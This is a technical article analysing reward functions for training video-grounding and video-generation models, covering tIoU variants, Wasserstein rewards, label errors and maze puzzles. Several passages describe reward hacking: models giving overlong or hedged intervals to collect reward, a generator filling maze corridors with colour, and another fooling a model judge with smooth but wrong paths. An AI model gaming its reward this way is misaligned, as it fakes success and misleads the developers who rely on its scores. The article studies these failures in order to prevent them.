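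Filtering the training examples can also help. Wang and colleagues started with 339,000 examples and kept 2,500, favouring those on which the base model's tIoU was around 0.3. On TVGBench, their own test of 800 queries, training on this selection gave an mIoU of 28.6%, compared with 27.4% for a random selection. But this filtering mostly removes events the model can't find yet, which may be the ones a developer most wants it to learn.

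### Overlong and partial answers

A model that can't locate the garlic can still earn some reward by answering "0 to 400", which always contains the event and scores 10/400, or 0.025. A ten-second interval placed at random scores about 0.020 on average, because it usually misses. When a model can't find the event, the reward therefore favors answering with the whole video, even though that answer gives no information about when the event happens.

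GRPO can make this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one rollout answers "0 to 100" and three others miss, the rewards are 0.10, 0, 0 and 0. The overlong answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect answer would get in its place. Zhu and colleagues leave out this division, which gives the overlong answer an advantage of 0.075 and a perfect answer 0.75. Anyone who rewards tIoU on hard queries has good reason to do the same.

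The longer the event is relative to the video, the more a model can score by answering with the whole video. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2025) lists average event and video lengths for five common test sets. Dividing the average event length by the average video length roughly estimates the score a model would get by always giving that answer.

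| Test set | Average event | Average video | Whole-video answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 40.2 s | 118 s | 0.34 |
| Charades-STA | 7.8 s | 29 s | 0.27 |
| QVHighlights | 32.2 s | 150 s | 0.21 |
| TACoS | 31.9 s | 368 s | 0.09 |
| Ego4D-NLQ | 10.7 s | 500 s | 0.02 |

On ActivityNet, always predicting the whole video would probably beat the 26.8% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored in Liu and colleagues' test. A designer should calculate this baseline for the training data and track the average length of the model's predictions during training. If the reward rises while the predictions grow longer than the labelled events, the model is probably learning to give imprecise answers.

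Wang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the event lasts for the whole 30-second video. Any interval that covers more than 30% of the video then scores above 0.3, wherever it lies. A prediction that runs from second 10 to second 25 scores 0.5, although its start and end times are both wrong.

When an event happens more than once, tIoU can score an incomplete answer above one that finds every occurrence. Suppose the cook adds garlic again between seconds 80 and 90. tIoU sums the shared time and the total time over all the intervals. A model that reports only 40 to 50 scores 10/20, or 0.50. A model that reports 40 to 50 and 88 to 98 finds both moments, though the second only roughly, and scores 12/28, or 0.43. Zhu and colleagues give an example with the same two scores. Here, adding a second interval of the right length raises the score only if it overlaps its moment by more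 than a third.

A model that is allowed to report several intervals can list every plausible candidate. If two ten-second moments are equally likely to be the right one, naming both always scores 0.5. Naming one scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.5, so tIoU gives the model no incentive to choose one.

### Adjusting the score for one interval

To deal with vague answers, Wang and colleagues multiply tIoU by two factors that shrink as the start and end times move away from the true ones. If $s$ and $e$ are the start and end of an interval and $D$ is the length of the video, their timestamp-aware IoU is

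$$R = \text{tIoU}\cdot\left(1-\frac{|s_P-s_T|}{D}\right)\left(1-\frac{|e_P-e_T|}{D}\right)$$

In the 30-second example, the correction lowers the score of the prediction 10 to 25 from 0.5 to 0.28. It lowers the score of the whole-video answer to the garlic query from 0.025 to 0.003, so a random ten-second guess now scores higher. But a prediction that misses the correct segment entirely still scores 0, because the score is multiplied by tIoU. The correction also hardly affects small errors in long videos. For example, the score of the prediction 38 to 48 falls only from 0.667 to 0.660.

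The evidence for this reward is mixed. In the simplest training set-up, it lowered R1@0.7 on TVGBench slightly, from 13.2% to 12.9%. When the model trained for several passes over the data, the new reward raised R1@0.7 from 14.2% to 16.4%, or about 18 more of the 800 queries. (The paper abbreviates the new reward as tIoU and plain temporal IoU as IoU, which makes its tables easy to misread.)

Guo, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *TAR*, address the misses instead. Ordinary code for tIoU sets the overlap to 0 when the intervals don't touch. Their soft IoU allows it to become negative:

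$$S = \frac{\min(e_P,e_T)-\max(s_P,s_T)}{\max(e_P,e_T)-\min(s_P,s_T)}$$

When the intervals overlap, this equals tIoU. When they don't, it is the negative of the gap between them divided by the time from the earliest start to the latest end. The prediction 52 to 62 scores −2/22, or −0.09, and 300 to 310 scores −250/270, or −0.93, so a group of predictions can now be ranked even if all of them miss.

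The formula also rewards making a wrong interval longer, in either direction. Extending the interval from 52–62 seconds to 52–100 seconds raises its score from −0.09 to −0.03, although the extra 38 seconds lead away from the garlic. And because every miss now scores below zero, the whole-video answer, at 0.025, becomes even more attractive than a guess. Guo and colleagues warn about wide intervals in another part of their reward, which rewards successive improvements. Without a term for accuracy, they say, the model may start from an overly wide interval and narrow it only slightly each time.

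On Charades-STA, soft IoU raised mIoU from 55.3% to 56.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 59.8% to 60.0% for one with 7 billion. The clips in this test average about 30 seconds, so a wrong prediction can't be very far from the right moment. The result is therefore weak evidence about long videos, where misses are more common and a reward that guides the model toward the right moment would help more.

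### A penalty for arbitrary intervals

VideoTemp-o3 looks for a relevant segment, examines it at a higher frame rate and then answers the question. Liu and colleagues warn that with plain tIoU, such a model may choose intervals arbitrarily, since even the worst interval costs it nothing. They subtract 0.1 whenever tIoU is below 0.1:

$$R = \begin{cases}\text{tIoU}-0.1 & \text{if } \text{tIoU}<0.1\\ \text{tIoU} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

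Both misses in the garlic example now score −0.1, so they still tie. The prediction 0 to 100 has a tIoU of exactly 0.1, so it is not penalized. Neither is any other interval that contains the event and is at most ten times as long as it.

Versions of the model trained with different interval rewards were tested on ReXTime, whose questions connect events at different times, and on VideoMMMU, which measures what a model can learn from educational videos.

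| Interval reward | ReXTime, mIoU | ReXTime, answers | VideoMMMU, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 71.4% | 48.7% |
| None | 26.2% | 73.7% | 51.6% |
| Plain tIoU | 23.8% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| tIoU with penalty | 29.5% | 74.4% | 53.2% |

In the third row, rewarding tIoU led to worse intervals than not rewarding intervals at all, and it lowered the VideoMMMU score below its level before reinforcement learning. This fits the suspicion that the model exploited the reward.

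It is harder to explain why such a small penalty would help so much. Under GRPO, a penalty shared by all rollouts in a group has no effect. The penalty also leaves the advantages unchanged if one rollout scores 0.67 and the other three miss. It can matter in other groups, such as when some rollouts overlap the event slightly and others overlap it well, or when the answer reward also differs. If a response without an interval earned 0, the penalty would also make an arbitrary interval worse than none. But these effects seem small next to a nine-point difference on VideoMMMU. The table has only one result for each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

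### Matching several moments

In *MUSEG*, Luo, Lou and colleagues (2025) designed a reward for queries with several correct intervals, such as a request to find every attempt by a weightlifter. They had found that 15 of 50 queries about a single moment could be solved by recognising a key object alone, compared with 4 of 50 about several moments. Training on queries about several moments therefore gives a model fewer chances to use this visual shortcut.

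Half of their reward is the overlap of all predicted intervals with all true ones. The other half compares the intervals in pairs. The program sorts both lists by start time and matches the first prediction with the first true interval, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair gets a score called NGIoU, and any interval left without a partner scores 0. For two intervals, NGIoU is simply soft IoU moved to a scale from 0 to 1:

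$$\text{NGIoU} = \frac{1+S}{2}$$

This formula gives the prediction 52 to 62 a score of 0.45 and the prediction 300 to 310 a score of 0.04. The prediction 0 to 100 scores 0.55, so the formula still favors overlong intervals.

The pairing discourages omissions. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the number of intervals the model reported fell well below the true number during training. On THUMOS14, a test with recurring sports actions, the score was 26.0% without pairing and 29.7% with it. They also tried choosing the pairs that give the highest total, which seems fairer but scored slightly lower, at 28.6%.

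Pairing by order can give different rewards to equally good answers. The two garlic moments run from 40 to 50 and from 80 to 90. A model that finds only the first gets 0.5 for the paired half of the reward, while a model that finds only the second gets 0.1, because the program compares its interval with the first moment. Splitting an interval also lowers the reward. If the model reports 40 to 45, 45 to 50 and 80 to 90, it covers exactly the right time, but the program matches the second piece with the second garlic moment and leaves the correct last interval without a partner. The paired half then falls from 1 to 0.31. Zhu and colleagues show a similar case, in which two predictions that cover identical time score 1.0 and 0.32.

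The overlap half has a more serious flaw if a developer implements the formula exactly as printed. It adds up the overlap of every predicted interval with every true one, so it counts a repeated interval every time it appears. For the original query with one garlic moment, answering "40 to 50" twice counts as 20 seconds of overlap, which is divided by 10 to give a score of 2. The paired half falls to 0.5, but the average is still 1.25, while a single correct answer earns 1. Ten repetitions earn 5.05. Merging the predicted intervals before scoring them prevents this.

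### Measuring how far the prediction has to move

Zhu and colleagues avoid pairing altogether. Imagine one kilogram of sand spread evenly over the predicted time and another kilogram spread evenly over the true time. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the average distance that the sand of the first pile has to travel to form the second, by the shortest arrangement. If $F_P(t)$ is the share of the predicted sand that lies before time $t$, and $F_T(t)$ the same for the true interval, then

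$$W = \int |F_P(t)-F_T(t)|\,dt$$

The program merges overlapping and adjoining intervals first, so splitting or repeating an interval makes no difference. It then turns the distance into a reward between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the total length of the true intervals, $|T|$:

$$R_{\text{W}} = e^{-W/|T|}$$

(The original adds a tiny constant to $|T|$ to avoid division by zero.) The full reward is tIoU plus $R_{\text{W}}$, minus 1 if the program can't read a valid interval from the response.

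When the predicted interval has the right length, $W$ is how far it is shifted from the event. The prediction 52 to 62 is 12 seconds late for a 10-second event, so its Wasserstein reward is $e^{-1.2}$, or 0.30. The prediction 300 to 310 is 260 seconds late, so its reward is $e^{-26}$, which is practically 0. For the prediction 0 to 100, the sand must move 22.8 seconds on average to fit between 40 and 50, so the reward is $e^{-2.28}$, or 0.10.

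The table compares all these rewards on the original query, with one garlic moment in a 400-second video.

| Prediction | tIoU | Timestamp-aware IoU | Soft IoU | tIoU with penalty | Matched segments | Wasserstein | tIoU + Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 48 s | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| 0 to 100 s | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 400 s | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
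| 52 to 62 s | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 300 to 310 s | 0 | 0 | −0.93 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the Wasserstein reward, alone or added to tIoU, ranks the near miss above the two overlong answers. The right order depends on the purpose. A viewer who wants to see the garlic would rather have 0 to 100 than a clip that starts just too late. For training, the near miss is arguably the better starting point, because it has the right length and needs only a small shift.

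The new reward also corrects the ranking in the example with two moments. Reporting only 40 to 50 gets a Wasserstein reward of 0.37, while reporting both 40 to 50 and 88 to 98 gets 0.82. With tIoU added, the totals are 0.87 and 1.25, so the more complete answer still scores higher.

This reward also discourages hedging. Suppose a model thinks a single event is equally likely to be at 40 to 50 or at 100 to 110. The full reward averages 1.0 if the model picks one interval and is always 0.55 if it names both. An interval halfway between them would earn only 0.05. The steep exponential is useful here because a reward that fell linearly with distance would treat the halfway interval as well as either candidate.

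### Where the Wasserstein reward fails

The same steepness makes the reward fall quickly for short events. The table shows how the reward for a prediction of the right length depends on how late it is.

| Length of event | 12 s late | 60 s late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 10 s | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 60 s | 0.82 | 0.37 |

A model looking for a two-second event in an hour of video will therefore get almost no guidance from most of its misses. In principle the rewards for these misses still differ slightly, but such small differences have almost no effect unless GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and *TimeLens2* omits that step.

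A designer could extend the reward to more distant predictions by setting a minimum divisor of, say, 30 seconds. A ten-second prediction that is 60 seconds late would then earn 0.14. But this would shrink the difference between good and excellent answers, because the reward for the prediction 38 to 48 would rise from 0.82 to 0.94.

A single distant false alarm also lowers the reward too much. If the model correctly reports both garlic moments but adds 300 to 310, a third of the sand is in the wrong place and must move more than 200 seconds. The Wasserstein reward falls from 1 to 0.02, and the total with tIoU is 0.69. A model that reports only one of the two moments gets 0.87. In this example, the total reward is higher for missing a real event than for adding a false one, while the matched-segment reward is higher for adding a false one. The total reward therefore ranks these errors the wrong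 way round for applications such as searching security footage, where a missed event is worse than a false alarm.

### How much the better reward gains

Zhu and colleagues compared three rewards while keeping the rest of the reinforcement learning unchanged. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B after SFT and tested each trained model on seven test sets. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Test set | Before reinforcement learning | tIoU | tIoU + matched NGIoU | tIoU + Wasserstein |
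|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| ActivityNet | 58.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 59.0 |
| QVHighlights | 69.2 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| VUE-TR | 50.9 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| VUE-TR-V2 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| MomentSeeker | 25.8 | 27.7 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| Ego4D-NLQ | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Average | 46.4 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

The Wasserstein reward did best on average, but it beat plain tIoU by only 0.7 points. About 40% of that gain came from QVHighlights, where training with plain tIoU lowered the score by two points and adding the Wasserstein reward brought it back to its starting level. On Ego4D-NLQ, where events average about 11 seconds in videos of more than eight minutes, the gain was 0.1. Models most need guidance after a miss on this kind of test, but the reward also fades fastest there.

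The paper attributes the advantage over matched NGIoU to the fragile pairing, and cites the results on VUE-TR and VUE-TR-V2, which require several intervals. Pairing can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gap, 1.6 points, is on QVHighlights, where the model outputs only one interval. NGIoU's more favourable treatment of overlong intervals may also contribute. The exact shape of the sand seems to matter little, since three other ways of spreading it, such as piling it up at the centres or boundaries of the intervals, averaged 47.4 to 47.6%.

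The evidence is clearer that the reward gives the model more groups of rollouts to learn from. Zhu and colleagues scored the same groups with and without the Wasserstein term. Adding the term reduced the share of groups in which all rewards were equal from 13.8% to 3.6%. Among groups in which every rollout had a tIoU of 0, 75.8% now contained different rewards, so some misses ranked above others. However, a group counts toward this share if any two of its rewards differ, however slightly, so the share probably includes groups whose differences are too small to change the model noticeably.

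They also report that the variance of rewards within a group quadrupled and that the average size of the advantages nearly doubled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maximum reward rose from 1 to 2, and doubling tIoU alone would also have quadrupled the variance and doubled the advantages. Larger advantages also make the penalty for drifting away from the reference model relatively weaker. A training run with doubled tIoU would show whether the larger reward scale accounts for part of the 0.7 points.

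To find out where the gain comes from, the team looked again at the 4,332 queries that the model trained with tIoU had missed completely. They sorted these misses by distance from the true interval and checked how the model trained with the Wasserstein reward did on the same queries.

| Distance of the original miss | Queries | New prediction overlaps | New mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 event length | 644 | 21.9% | 7.5% |
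| 1 to 5 event lengths | 808 | 15.8% | 4.0% |
| More than 5 event lengths | 2,880 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| All | 4,332 | 10.0% | 2.8% |

The new model recovered near misses more often than distant ones, as one would expect if the reward works by indicating direction. But the comparison includes only queries on which the first model scored 0, so the second model could not do worse on them. A second run with plain tIoU would also have recovered some by chance, especially near misses, where a small shift is enough. A fair test would repeat the tIoU training with a different random seed and also count the queries that each model lost.

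In the table, two-thirds of the misses were more than five event lengths away from the event, where the Wasserstein reward is below 0.007, and 94% of these still missed after training. In most of these cases the model was probably looking at the wrong part of the video, and a smoother reward does little to fix that.

The Wasserstein term takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time, so even a small gain may justify it, especially for events that last longer than a few seconds. But the choice between these rewards made little difference compared with SFT on newly labelled data, which had already raised the same model's average from 34.7% to 46.4%.

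## Where the ground truth comes from and how often it is wrong

An exact rule such as tIoU is only as reliable as the stored interval. Suppose the cook adds garlic from second 40 to 50 and again from 80 to 90, but the person who labelled the video noticed only the first time. A model that reports both moments is correct but gets a tIoU of 10/20, or 0.5, while a model that reports only the first gets 1. If the other two rollouts in a group of four miss both moments and score 0, GRPO gives the incomplete answer an advantage of +1.51 and the complete one only +0.30, which teaches the model to leave out the second moment.

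### An audit of human labels

People labelled the three most widely used test sets for temporal grounding: Charades-STA, ActivityNet and QVHighlights. *TimeLens* had annotators check these labels against a list of requirements. A query must be clear ("the game continues" fails), its event must occur in the video, and no other query for the same video may describe the same event. The query also must not reveal when the event happens, as "ending credits" does, because a model can then answer from the wording alone. The labelled interval must include all the footage that matches the query and nothing else.

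Annotators found these requirements too abstract to apply, so the team turned them into simple choices. An annotator watched the whole video without sound and recorded that the event happened once, several times or not at all, or that they couldn't tell. The original interval stayed hidden so that it couldn't influence the judgement. The same annotator then corrected the query where necessary and marked new start and end times. A second annotator checked the result, and the team sent back whole batches with too many errors.

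In Charades-STA, 34.9% of the samples had inaccurate annotations and 20.6% repeated another query for the same video. A repeated query can have a correct label, but it counts the same event twice. Across the three test sets, the team rewrote or revised 6,463 of the 9,404 queries it kept (69%) and marked new intervals for the other 2,941. Many of the 6,463 queries were only vague, so the 69% doesn't measure how many intervals were wrong.

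These corrections changed which models ranked highest. The table gives mIoU in percent for two of Google's proprietary Gemini models and three open models. VideoChat-R1, like Time-R1, was trained with interval rewards.

| Model | Charades-STA, original | Charades-STA, corrected | ActivityNet, original | ActivityNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6 | 52.8 | – | 58.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31.1 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 52.5 |
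| VideoChat-R1-7B | 60.8 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 |
| Time-R1-7B | 58.1 | 36.6 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.6 | 39.3 | 26.4 | 31.4 |

Correcting the errors in Charades-STA lowered VideoChat-R1's score by 27 points and raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's by 18. If the errors had been random, they would have lowered every model's score, and correcting them would have raised every score. The most likely explanation is that the errors follow patterns that some open models had learned. VideoChat-R1's training data came from a single domain, which would have made the patterns easier to learn.

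The comparison has some weaknesses. The original scores of VideoChat-R1 and Time-R1 come from those models' own papers, which may have used different settings. The corrected ActivityNet set is also a sample with a more even spread of video lengths, so its videos differ as well as its labels. And the reversal did not occur everywhere. On QVHighlights, Gemini-2.5-Flash was well ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B both before and after the corrections. Still, a swing of 45 points between two models is too large to ignore, and anyone comparing published scores should check which version of the labels they use. (The comparison of interval rewards in *TimeLens2* used the corrected versions.)

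*TimeLens* applied the same audit to a sample from common training sets and found an even higher error rate. There were too many labels to correct by hand, so it discarded them and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write new queries and intervals for about 20,000 videos. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same method on the new data instead of the old raised mIoU from 35.6% to 48.3% on the corrected Charades-STA, from 31.3% to 43.1% on ActivityNet and from 44.6% to 56.7% on QVHighlights. The queries changed along with the intervals, so more accurate times may account for only part of the gain. The total gain of about 12 points is far larger than what the Wasserstein reward added to plain tIoU.

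### Where an event begins

Annotators can disagree about an interval without any of them being wrong. The cook could be said to start adding garlic when she picks up the bowl, when she tilts it or when the first piece lands in the pan. The *TimeLens* instructions tell annotators to pause the video near each boundary and find the time as accurately as possible, but looking more closely doesn't settle which of the three moments counts as the start, because that depends on a convention.

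The table shows the tIoU between two people's intervals for the same event when they disagree by two seconds at one or both ends.

| The other person's interval | 5-second event | 60-second event |
|---|---|---|
| Starts 2 s earlier | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Starts 2 s later | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Starts and ends 2 s later | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Starts 2 s earlier, ends 2 s later | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Starts 2 s later, ends 2 s earlier | 0.20 | 0.93 |

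The choice of convention hardly matters for the minute-long event, but if two people both correctly located the five-second event, their annotations would usually fail R1@0.7 when scored against each other.

GRPO can turn this difference into a strong training signal. Suppose all four rollouts find the five-second event, but one follows the annotator's convention exactly and the others score 0.71, 0.71 and 0.60. The advantages are +1.64, −0.29, −0.29 and −1.06. The first rollout's advantage is close to the +1.73 it would get if it alone had found the event. On short events that the model already finds, it may therefore learn mostly how one group of annotators draws boundaries. This is useful if the developer's users share that convention, but otherwise the test score will rise without the product improving.

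*TimeLens* doesn't report how closely its annotators agreed, but a developer can measure agreement with little effort by having two people label the same hundred clips. If their intervals for short events typically overlap by 0.7, differences between scores above 0.7 mean little, and the reward could give full credit for any overlap above that level. However, more groups would then give no training signal.

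### Labelling by machine

People can't label hundreds of thousands of long videos at a reasonable cost, so developers increasingly use other models. In *TimeLens2*, Zhu and colleagues describe one of the more careful attempts, which produced a training set called TimeLens2-93K. They avoided asking a model to search a whole film at once, because it may pick a similar event or miss a repetition. Their method narrows the search in stages:

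1. They collected 34,867 YouTube videos, from under a minute to over an hour long, and cut them at scene changes into clips of 20 to 60 seconds.
2. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote a time-stamped caption for each clip and a summary of the whole video.
3. A second model, Kimi-K2.5, used the captions to write queries, and listed every clip whose caption matched each query.
4. Two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-30B and TimeLens-8B, separately watched the listed clips and gave the exact interval or intervals to the nearest second, or reported that the event wasn't there.
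5. The team kept a label only if the two answers had a tIoU above 0.9. It used Qwen's times, since averaging could have produced boundaries that neither model had chosen.
6. An embedding model, which turns text and video into comparable vectors, checked whether the selected footage matched the query. The team dropped labels with a similarity below 0.5.
7. Qwen3-VL-235B looked at the three seconds on either side of each remaining boundary and moved the boundary to the point where the scene changed. The program then joined intervals separated by a second or less.

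This left 93,232 labels for 23,793 videos, and 13% of the labels have more than one interval.

The 0.9 threshold is stricter for short events than for long ones. If two intervals differ by one second at one end, the shorter one has to last at least ten seconds for their tIoU to exceed 0.9. For anything shorter, the two models' times have to match to the second at both ends, while on a minute-long event they can differ by five seconds. The filter therefore probably removes many correct labels for brief events, where accurate times matter most for the reward.

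Zhu and colleagues measured each stage's contribution by training Qwen3-VL-4B with SFT on the labels from different points and averaging its mIoU over seven test sets.

| Training labels | Number of labels | Average mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| All of TimeLens-8B's answers | 999,200 | 42.0% |
| All of Qwen3-VL-30B's answers | 735,400 | 42.0% |
| Qwen's answers that passed the agreement test | 174,200 | 43.4% |
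| Those that also matched the query | 93,200 | 44.1% |
| The same labels with refined boundaries | 93,200 | 45.8% |

The model gained 7.3 of its eventual 11.1 points from the unfiltered labels, so it learned a lot even from poor labels. But clean labels were far more efficient. Training on 5% of the final data, about 4,700 labels, brought the model to 42.8%, higher than training on all 735,400 unfiltered labels did. These runs used SFT, and the benefit of clean labels could be larger or smaller when they serve as a reward.

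Refining the boundaries brought the largest gain of any filtering stage, but almost all of it came from three of the seven test sets. On Charades-STA, ActivityNet and QVHighlights, mIoU rose by an average of 3.8 points. On the other four it rose by an average of 0.1, and two of them got worse by half a point. *TimeLens* had relabelled the first three under a single set of instructions, so the gain may simply mean that Qwen3-VL-235B places boundaries much as those annotators did. Joining nearby intervals may also have helped, because these three test sets accept only one interval per query.

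### What agreement between models can't catch

Agreement between two models is good evidence that a label is correct only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each finds the right interval for 70% of queries. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers almost never match, they agree on 49% of the queries, and nearly all of those labels are correct. Now suppose both make the same mistake on 10% of the queries, perhaps because they confuse stirring with adding, but their errors are independent on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they now agree on 64% of the queries, and 16% of the agreed labels are wrong. Shared mistakes can therefore raise the agreement rate while making the labels worse, so a high rate doesn't prove that the labels are good.

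Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't rule out a shared error, so they added the check against the query. They argue that their two models are different enough to provide separate views. But TimeLens-8B is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, and the captions, the similarity check and the boundary refinement also rely on Qwen3-VL models. If models in this family tend to overlook a kind of event, the later stages will probably miss it too.

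The two models also can't find what the captions left out. They receive only the clips listed in step 3, so if a caption doesn't mention the second helping of garlic, their answers will agree on the first moment alone. A complete answer then loses reward, as in the example at the start of this section. Events that no caption mentions never become queries, and the agreement test removes many events that are hard to locate. As a result, the training data is skewed towards events that existing models detect well.

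Using models from different companies reduces the risk of shared errors. For a training set called PARSE-60K, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, had Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini-2.5-Pro take turns writing labels and judging each other's. People also reviewed half of the 60,000 labels. A single score below 6 sent back a whole batch of 1,000, and this happened to 28.3% of batches. If poor labels were scattered at random, fewer than one in a thousand would be enough to produce this figure. That is far below the error rates in the *TimeLens* audit, so either the labels are much better or the reviewers were more lenient.

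The safest check is to have people watch a random sample of the final videos from start to finish, without seeing the stored interval. If 30 of 300 labels are wrong, the whole set's error rate is probably between 7% and 14%. This check takes a few days of work for short clips, and it catches omissions that comparing two models on preselected clips misses.

### Puzzles with a known solution

A designer can avoid labelling by having a program create each task along with its answer. Several teams have done this for models that generate video instead of answering in text. For example, the model is given a picture of a maze and must generate a video of a ball travelling to the exit. Another program then tracks the ball and checks its path. The model turns random noise into a video over a series of steps. Adding fresh noise during those steps produces a group of different attempts for GRPO to compare.

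For a method called VideoRLVR, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, generated 10,000 training examples of each of three puzzles. In the maze, the reward multiplies a score for connecting start and exit by a score for respecting the walls, so failing at either one ruins the total. In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured dots until the paths fill the grid. The reward there is a weighted sum:

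$$R = 0.15\,R_{\text{valid}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{dots}} + 0.30\,R_{\text{connected}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{filled}}$$

The four parts measure whether paths connect matching dots, whether the original dots remain, whether each colour forms one connected area, and how much of the grid the paths cover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, half of the reward is for boxes in the right place and half is for the share of moves that are legal.

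Sums like these give partial credit for doing very little. A FlowFree video in which nothing happens keeps all its dots and earns at least 0.35, and a Sokoban video in which the player makes legal moves but solves nothing earns 0.5. The rewards still increased the share of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | After SFT | After twice as much SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
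| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | 2.7% | 6.1% |

Reinforcement learning did better than further imitation on all three, but it generated 16 videos for every puzzle, so the comparison doesn't control for computing time. The model still fails more than 90% of FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles.

Partial credit mattered most where the model rarely succeeded. When the reward was 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise, the maze score rose to 72.9%, slightly higher than with the graded reward. The FlowFree score stayed at about 2.5% after 1,000 training steps. If every attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, all 16 attempts fail in 68% of groups. The real share of groups with no success was probably higher, because the successes would cluster on the easiest puzzles.

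Knowing the solution did not prevent reward hacking. When Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, the generator learned to fill every corridor of the maze with colour, which earns the maximum reward because it connects the start to the exit without crossing a wall. Restoring the penalty stopped this behaviour, but the reward rule would still give a filled maze full marks. The success rate in the table can't detect the problem because it also checks only for a connection and intact walls. A separate metric, which measures how much of the drawn path belongs to the correct one, can. It rose slightly, from 80.2% to 82.1%, which suggests that the final model was not filling the mazes. A direct fix would be to subtract reward for every coloured square outside the solution.

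### Mazes with a stricter rule, and a judge that failed

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, compare the ball's path with the shortest solution step by step. Their reward is

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{exact}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{prefix}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fidelity}}$$

Here $R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 only for a perfect path, and $R_{\text{prefix}}$ is the share of the solution completed before the first mistake. The last term measures how well the maze stays the same throughout the video, because a model could otherwise reach the exit by making walls disappear. If the ball first leaves the correct path on the seventh of ten steps and the maze doesn't change, the reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

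The team also tried replacing these rules with a multimodal judge, asking Qwen2.5-VL whether each video solved the maze. The generator soon learned to produce a clearly visible ball that moved smoothly and purposefully along the wrong path, and the judge gave these videos high scores. The team tested only one judge model, and a newer one might follow the path more reliably. But the failure makes sense, because checking a maze requires comparing every step with the walls, whereas purposeful movement is obvious at a glance and usually accompanies a correct solution in ordinary videos.

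With the rule-based reward, results varied by type of maze. In a trap field, the ball has to avoid marked squares.

| Maze type | Perfect path, SFT | Perfect path, reinforcement learning | Reaches goal, SFT | Reaches goal, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Irregular | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Trap field | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
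| 3D | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

The model learned to take the shortest route much more often, but it didn't reach the goal more often. The paper says that reinforcement learning improved every maze type on every measure, but its figures for irregular mazes contradict this. In Sokoban, the score for keeping the maze unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. The paper doesn't explain this drop, and the model may have been changing the puzzle to make it easier.

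When a robot navigates real surroundings, more than one path can be correct, and the only reference is a video recorded while a person steered the robot to the target. Liu and colleagues reward the generated video for resembling that recording. An image model turns the frames of both videos into vectors, and the reward combines their average similarity (weight 0.5), the similarity of the first and last frames (0.3) and how closely the pace of change matches (0.2). Using this reward roughly halved the errors in the robot's implied position compared with the original model. But the reward measures how alike two videos look, which is a much looser test than checking a path through a maze, and a different, equally good route would score lower. The model also receives the first frame as input, so it gets nearly 0.15 of the reward however well it navigates.

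### Whether the skill carries over

A solved maze is useful only if the model learns something that also helps elsewhere, and here the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on 3D mazes drew a perfect path in 94.4% of them, but in only 6.9% of irregular mazes and in no regular ones. Changing the colours and textures reduced the score on 3D mazes to 79.2% and on trap fields from 90.3% to zero. (The paper reports identical results for two different new textures in every maze type and on every measure, which looks like a copying error, so these figures need caution.)

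VideoRLVR scored 60.2 on a collection of unfamiliar visual puzzles, compared with 26.2 for CogVideoX1.5, another generator of similar size. But VideoRLVR didn't start from CogVideoX1.5, and without scores for the model it did start from, before and after SFT, we can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. Neither team tested questions about ordinary footage, which their models couldn't answer in text.

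In *ViSS-R1*, Fang, Song and colleagues offer more relevant evidence, because they trained a model that does answer such questions. A program alters an ordinary video, and the model is asked what, if anything, it changed. The program may rotate all the frames (four options), play the video backwards or leave it alone (two), or cut it into four clips and swap two of them (six). It alters still images in similar ways. The correct answer is whatever the program did, so nobody has to label anything.

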